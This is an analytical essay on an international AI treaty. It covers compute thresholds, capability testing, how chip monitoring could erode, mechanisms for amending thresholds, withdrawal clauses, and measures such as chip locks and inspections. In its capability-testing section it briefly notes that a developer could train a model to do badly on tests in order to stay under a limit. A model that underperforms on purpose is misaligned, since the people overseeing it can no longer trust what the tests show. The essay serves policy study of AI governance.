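A rule about what models can do would not go out of date merely because training became more efficient. For example, a treaty ban on models that can design a biological weapon would apply however little computation was used to train them.

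Such abilities are hard to test for. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend on how the tester words the questions, what software surrounds the model and how much computation it may use to answer. Many tests become too easy within months or years, so governments would have to keep agreeing on new ones. To stay under a limit, a developer could also train its model to do badly on the test. And by the time a finished model is tested, the developer already has it and can copy it.

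Measuring computation and testing capabilities work better together. Inspectors can use the amount of computation to decide which training runs to look at before they start, and tests show whether models trained with a given amount have become more dangerous. The draft treaty does this in part, by providing for tests of models trained between the two thresholds and allowing its technical body to pause a run that showed worrying abilities.

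### How chip monitoring could weaken

With 2025 methods, the 16 H100s that the draft lets owners keep unmonitored would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The allowance is safe only while a two-year training run is impractical. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after two years of such progress the same chips could produce a model as capable as the 10^24 FLOP model in about 81 days. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, it would take about 20 days.

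Hardware is improving too, though more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. The draft measures computing capacity instead of counting chips, so its rules would still cover faster chips, but more people would be able to afford a given capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the same capacity would cost half as much in less than three years. The same paper concludes that monitoring must cover more computing power over time, or cover a lot from the start.

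Other technical changes could also cause problems. In 2025, training a large model required much faster connections between chips than running one did. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections in a data centre to prevent training while still allowing models to run. This would work less well if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips, or across many small sites. More efficient chips would use less electricity, which would make a hidden data centre harder to find. And if models gained more of their ability from long computation while answering, the amount of computation used in training would be a poorer measure of what they could do.

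A register of chips would still be useful, just as Open Skies flights remained useful to countries without satellites even as satellites improved. Governments would still know roughly how much computing power each country had, though they would know less about what the country could do with it.

### Changing a number without a new treaty

Negotiators have long known that technical details go out of date, and several agreements let the parties change them without renegotiating everything. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers. The European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, also uses a technical detail of this kind. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

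| What can change | Who can change it | What can block the change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's 10^25 threshold | The European Commission | An objection by the European Parliament or the member states' governments within three months, or six if they extend the period |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals | Its Executive Council recommends a change, which takes effect if no member objects | An objection within 90 days, which sends the question to all the members |
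| The Montreal Protocol's phase-out schedules | A two-thirds majority, if consensus fails | The lack of a majority among either developed or developing countries |
| New START's technical procedures | Both parties, through their commission | Either party |
| The draft AI treaty's thresholds | The head of its technical body in an emergency, for 30 days, and then its Executive Council | The United States or China |

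The European Commission has the easiest task, because its power to change the threshold explicitly covers better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It may need to raise the threshold as developers use more computation and ordinary models cross 10^25, or lower it because better methods will let some very capable models stay below. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds. But it works within a union that has its own parliament and court, while the United States and China have no such institutions above them.

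The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what an AI treaty would need. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which the convention's lists did not include. In November 2019, the members agreed to add such agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If AI efficiency tripled every year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall to about a twelfth in that time.

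Novichok was still illegal despite the gap in the lists, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors must check. The draft AI treaty similarly combines a general ban on developing superintelligence with numerical limits. A general ban is hard to verify, but it would keep developing superintelligence illegal even if the numerical limits were out of date.

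New START's commission could adjust technical procedures but not the cap on warheads. For AI, the threshold is the cap, because it determines who may train what. Members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote one another, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept being outvoted on such a question. The draft treaty therefore gives both a veto. This is a problem when they disagree, because a threshold that the head of the technical body lowers in an emergency goes back up after 30 days if either government withholds its approval.

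The treaty could reverse this by lowering the thresholds automatically every year unless both governments agreed to stop. A deadlock would then make the rules stricter instead of weaker. But estimates of yearly progress range from 3 to 60 times, so any fixed schedule would probably be wrong. If the thresholds fell too quickly, they would ban harmless work and give a dissatisfied government a good reason to leave.

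### An outdated number or an outdated agreement

A government could show that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP was out of date by training a dangerous model with less computation, which would be a good argument for lowering the threshold. To show that the agreement itself was out of date, the government would have to show that lowering the threshold could not help. It might argue that computation no longer had much to do with capability, that inspectors could no longer find the relevant chips, or that researchers had learned to make such models safe. Each of these claims would need its own evidence, because an estimate of algorithmic progress would not prove any of them.

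The legal argument would be weak even if the number was badly out of date. Article 62 does not cover changes that the parties foresaw, and the draft treaty's commentary predicts that algorithms will improve. The parties' obligations would not become heavier either. A fixed cap on computation becomes easier to comply with as methods improve, because each party can build better models without exceeding it. The departing government's real complaint would be that the cap no longer protected it from its rivals. That complaint is serious, but a lower cap might address it.

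The title of legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's essay on treaties and new technologies, *Jurisprudential space junk*, suggests a comparison between outdated treaties and dead satellites still in orbit. If nobody updates the threshold in an AI treaty, the treaty could likewise stay in force after technology has made it obsolete. It could then be worse than useless if governments took compliance with it as proof of safety.

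## Rules for leaving an AI agreement

Even if governments kept the thresholds of an AI agreement up to date, one of them might eventually want to leave. Treaty scholars have long disagreed about how difficult leaving should be. A government signs more readily, and promises more, if it knows it can get out of a bad bargain. But if leaving is easy, governments will leave or threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will hesitate to spend much on an arrangement that may not last. Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* adds that very strict exit rules can also backfire, because states may refuse to sign, or may sign and then cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome.

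Both worries apply to AI. A state that joined the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put its chips under inspection and stop its companies' largest projects, which is a lot to give up if a partner could leave a year later. But no government knows what AI will be able to do in five years, so each will want a way out.

### How often states leave treaties

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties published by the United Nations. According to Helfer's summary of the results, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The usual notice period was twelve or six months. Most of the sampled treaties were between two states, and Helfer thinks exit clauses are more common in treaties with more parties. Nearly all of the best-known arms-control treaties have them.

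To measure how often states use these clauses, *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted formal exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, using records from the UN and other organisations. It left out treaties without an exit clause and exit notices that states cancelled before they took effect. It found 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, so a few treaties must have lost many members.

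States had left 14 per cent of the treaties from the late 1940s, compared with 3.5 per cent of the whole group. Helfer suggests that governments may be discarding treaties that have become outdated. This is plausible, but states have also had more time to leave older treaties, and the records rarely give their reasons for leaving.

*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a study from the University of Washington, counts more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. The states most prone to leaving include Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands, which are also among the most active in international cooperation. Many exits are probably routine, such as leaving an old labour convention after joining its replacement.

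These studies suggest that an exit clause does not usually lead to mass withdrawal. They can't show whether the clause persuaded anyone to join, because treaties that governments refused to negotiate are missing from the data. Low average withdrawal rates also don't offer much comfort for AI, because an agreement that depends on the United States and China, unlike a treaty with 190 members, can't survive losing one of them.

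A clause can also delay a departure. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate, but the agreement ruled out withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, and the country was out for 107 days (Huikuri, 2023). The three-year bar no longer applied when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, so he had to wait only a year. He had also said in 2017 that the United States would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, so the delay preserved its membership more than its cooperation. An AI agreement would gain little from a state that remained a member but refused to admit inspectors.

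Another reason to make exit easy is that a rising power may insist on it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats easy exit as a concession that states make to win such a power's agreement. China might want this concession, because a freeze would keep it in second place. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, according to the estimate Finke uses.

### Two proposals

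Scher and colleagues and Finke both assume limits on training computation but would let states leave on very different terms.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice before withdrawal | Twelve months | Four months |
| Condition for withdrawal | Certification that the departing state cannot build dangerous AI systems | Extraordinary events |
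| If the parties never agree to relax the limits | The limits stay | The agreement ends |

Part of the difference comes from what each expects from AI. Scher and colleagues expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so in their view a departing state endangers everyone, including itself. Finke also takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he expects large economic benefits from AI and wants the parties to plan how they will relax the limits.

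A fixed term like Finke's is common. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) found that the typical agreement in another random sample of treaties had a finite duration. Finke adds a new organisation that would spend the five years working out when AI development could safely resume.

Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when developers have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if similar provisions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, because he assumes that governments willing to sign would fear AI about as much as governments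 feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Finke rates it high on | Medium on | Low on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | Accuracy | Sovereignty, verifiability | Precedent |
| No AI-related incidents | Verifiability | Accuracy, sovereignty | Precedent |
| A global AI development project | Verifiability | Accuracy | Sovereignty, precedent |
| No condition at all | Verifiability | Accuracy, precedent | Sovereignty |
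| Fixed time limit | Verifiability, precedent | Sovereignty | Accuracy |
| Extraordinary events | Sovereignty | Precedent | Accuracy, verifiability |
| Leaving the conditions for later (accuracy and verifiability not rated) | Sovereignty | Precedent | – |

These ratings are Finke's judgement alone, and some are doubtful. For example, Finke rates an absence of incidents as highly verifiable. But Finke also says that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused an incident, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident.

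Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high rating for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. One option is to pay testers to try to make a model produce harmful output. In a study that Finke cites, testers worked for 3,000 hours without finding a method that succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days.

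Finke therefore leaves the conditions for later, much as the ozone negotiators agreed on research in 1985 and on binding limits in 1987. But the AI limits would apply from the start, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

The agreement is weakest after five years, when it ends unless the parties agree on either the organisation's conditions or an extension. Any party could then end it by refusing to cooperate, much as Russia ended the Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2024. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, but the United States and China would surely both insist on being in it. He also acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing.

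### Where the four months come from

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider's data centre opened.

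In this scenario, four months is the longest notice period that a signatory could safely accept. With the twelve months that Scher and colleagues want, the outsider might train for eight months while the signatory waited to leave. But Finke's reasoning is about protecting the state that wants to leave. A notice period also gives the remaining parties time to prepare for that state's departure, and his reasoning does not show how much time they would need.

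Finke also assumes a limit about as high as one American data centre's share of a current frontier training run. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is much lower, so an outsider would need a much smaller site and could probably build it faster. Even four months might then be too long for the state that wanted to leave.

Finke's appendix misstates two of the precedents. It gives the notice period of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires three. It also says Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period. But Article XXIII kept the 1922 treaty in force until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

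Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the naval treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty let a party end it without giving reasons. It set a long minimum term and required long notice, so it is better evidence for delaying exit than for forbidding it.

### A party that already has the chips

Suppose that a state has 100,000 chips in working data centres, that each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that a training run uses 40 per cent of this capacity. Together the chips perform

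100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

At that rate they reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

This covers only the final training run, and assumes that the chips have power and fast connections and that the data and software are ready. Developers normally run many experiments first, and a team that had not trained a large model for years would make mistakes. If the whole effort took ten times as much computation as the final run, the state would need about three days to produce the smaller model and nine and a half months to produce the larger one. It could shorten these times by preparing during the notice period.

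A state leaving the agreement would not need time to build data centres, because the draft treaty lets countries keep chips in monitored ones to run permitted models. The state could therefore comply fully throughout a notice period of four or twelve months, with inspectors in every data centre, and still have a model trained with 10^26 FLOP about a month after the inspectors left.

Notice would still be useful, because the other parties would know when a state was leaving and, from the inspectors' counts, roughly what it could train. They could negotiate, threaten sanctions or prepare their own chips. If only two powers mattered and one left, the other could resume training on the same day, so a long notice period would prevent a surprise head start. That may be enough for a government that fears losing a race, but it does not help if the AI would be dangerous whoever built it.

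This is why Scher and colleagues want certification as well as notice. If a state had to give up most of its chips before leaving, it would need to buy new ones and perhaps build somewhere to house them, so construction time would matter. The nuclear deal with Iran had a similar effect. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, so when it began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, it had to rebuild its stock.

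Governments would object strongly to certification. A state that wanted to leave in order to build more advanced AI would gain almost nothing by leaving lawfully. Its generals would object to surrendering its chips just when it had decided that its supreme interests were in danger. If the draft's Executive Council had to approve the certificate, the United States and China could each block the other from leaving. A fixed limit on chips, written into the treaty, would reduce that problem.

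A state might also leave without the certificate. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an exit that breaks a treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the state remains a party and may be in breach. North Korea has been in that kind of dispute since 2003. The draft treaty also provides for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting the development of superintelligence. A government could read the provision on disruption as permission for sabotage or an attack, which would make it warier of signing.

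### Making an abrupt exit harder

After a state gave notice, inspectors could carry out an exit inspection to record how many chips it had, where they were and what they had trained. The remaining parties could later compare this record with satellite images and sales records. But a government that wants to hide something can refuse inspectors before giving notice, as Russia did in 2022, months before it suspended New START. Frequent routine inspections are therefore more valuable than a thorough final one, because they keep the latest count recent.

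The agreement could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal, which would release the other parties sooner. This would prevent a state from keeping the benefits of membership while ignoring its duties, as Russia did for almost four years under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. But it might also end the agreement by accident when inspections stop for a good reason, as they did between the United States and Russia during the pandemic in 2020. A short grace period for emergencies would help, but a state with 100,000 chips could train a model well beyond the draft's limit in just a week.

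A stronger remedy is to design the chips so that they need the other parties' consent to run. Finke mentions systems in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would work even against a state that suspended the agreement without notice, provided that state could not bypass the locks.

How well the locks worked would depend on how often the chips needed new permission. If they needed it every 30 days, the state in the example could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP before its permission ran out. With weekly permission it could reach about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and with daily permission about 3.5 × 10^24, which is still above the draft's limit. Engineers might also remove the locks eventually, and older chips would not have them. The locks would mainly delay the state, but a few extra months would be far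 more useful than a 7-hour warning.

The locks would also give each power a veto over the other's chips. The chips that train models can also run software for hospitals, banks and military planning, and neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other switch those off in a crisis. Requiring permission from two of three parties would stop one rival from acting alone, but both powers would have to trust the third party. They could also limit the locks to data centres used for large training runs and exempt essential services, though the exempt chips might then be the easiest to misuse.

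Putting the largest data centres in third countries would separate the chips from the governments most likely to want them. If a state stopped cooperating, the host could cut the power or keep that state's engineers out. Unlike inspections, this would work without the departing state's goodwill. But the host would become a target for bribery, spying or invasion, and it might favour one side. Military and intelligence agencies would be very unlikely to agree to keep their most sensitive work abroad. Hosting in third countries might therefore suit a few shared civilian data centres better than a whole country's chips.

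Scheduled reviews are much easier to accept. They would give a dissatisfied government a regular chance to ask for different limits, which matters because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. A government that had never raised its complaint at a review would find it harder to claim it had no alternative to leaving. But reviews can't stop a determined government from leaving. The United States left the ABM Treaty even though it and Russia had reviewed the treaty every five years until 1993.

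Governments could also give the inspectors a mandate that continues until the parties agree to end it, so that a single power could not end the inspections by blocking a renewal, as Russia did in 2024. The budget should also continue by default, or opponents could end the inspections by blocking the funding. But a mandate without an end date does not guarantee access, as UNMOVIC kept its mandate through years without access to Iraq.

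States might fear that a permanent inspectorate would outlive its purpose, as the Korean limits on new weapons did. An agreement could address this by giving the limits and the inspections separate terms. The limits could expire after five years, as Finke proposes, while inspectors kept counting chips and reporting large training runs. Each government would regain its freedom to train and could still see what the other was doing. But once the limits ended, companies and armed forces would see less reason to admit inspectors.

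### When a state outside the agreement is catching up

A party to an AI agreement would most likely call it obsolete on the grounds that an outsider was catching up. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China made a deal without enforcing it on everyone else, the next closest developer would overtake them, probably within a couple of years. The party's argument would be serious, because inspectors would be confirming that it was holding back while nobody inspected the outsider. Better methods would steadily reduce the number of chips the outsider needed. By the time intelligence agencies were certain of its progress, it might be too late to respond. Sanctions might not stop the outsider, since years of them did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

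Other governments would first want evidence about the outsider's chips. Finke assumes the signatories are China and NATO members, which would leave out Taiwan and South Korea. Those two make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the memory they use. Including them in the agreement would probably do more to prevent an outsider from catching up than any withdrawal clause.

A government that wanted to leave would also have a reason to exaggerate. When the United States argued in 2026 that China's growing arsenal had made New START outdated, it overstated how close that arsenal was to the treaty's limits. The AI agreement's technical body could publish regular estimates of the chips held outside the agreement. These estimates would be imperfect, but the departing state's partners could use them to check its claim without relying only on that state's intelligence.

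Even an accurate claim about an outsider would not settle whether leaving was wise. Withdrawal doesn't stop the outsider, and it adds another developer without limits. A government might reasonably accept that result if the danger is losing a military or economic advantage. If the danger is that nobody can control superintelligence, another unrestricted developer makes it worse, unless the departing state can build such a system safely and the outsider can't. The departing state and the outsider would each probably believe that it was the one able to build it safely.

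The parties could loosen the limits instead of withdrawing. Helfer lists "escalator clauses" among the devices that make treaties flexible, and the London Naval Treaty of 1936 had one. It let a party build beyond the limits, after telling the others, if a country outside the treaty was doing so. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used this provision to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building. An AI agreement could let its parties raise the training limit together, by a stated amount, while inspections continued. This would preserve more of the agreement than withdrawal would, but it would allow more dangerous models.

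If the treaty said that an outsider might catch up, a party could hardly claim that it had not foreseen this when it happened. That matters because Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, requires that the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests that an outsider's progress could satisfy Article 62, but he does not discuss this condition.

A departing state might still argue that the parties had foreseen a different kind of progress. For example, the text might mention a country slowly buying chips, when the outsider had actually found a way to train with a hundredth of the computation. Broad wording would leave less room for that argument. Leaving the risk out of the text would not help a departing state much either, because both proposals discuss it openly and everyone would know which countries had not signed.

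Losing the Article 62 argument would matter little to a state if the agreement had a withdrawal clause. Helfer thinks governments now seldom plead changed circumstances because leaving under such a clause is simpler and legally safer. Naming the risk might strengthen a claim under the clause by helping to show that an outsider's progress was related to the treaty's subject. The text could specify how much computing power an outsider must have, and require the parties to discuss raising the limit before one of them withdraws. This would keep a party from using just any foreign data centre as an excuse to leave.

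The departing state would probably still decide for itself whether its supreme interests were in jeopardy. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* argues that it must decide in good faith, which is hard to enforce. A numerical test would at least give the other parties a way to judge whether it had done so.

If the parties named the risk but left out a withdrawal clause, a state might have no lawful way to withdraw on its own unless another party broke the agreement. It could argue that the nature of the agreement implied a right to withdraw. But Helfer notes that in 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause. The Commission did not adopt his list, so the point remains open. A government that saw an outsider about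 to overtake it would probably shut out the inspectors and argue about the law afterwards.
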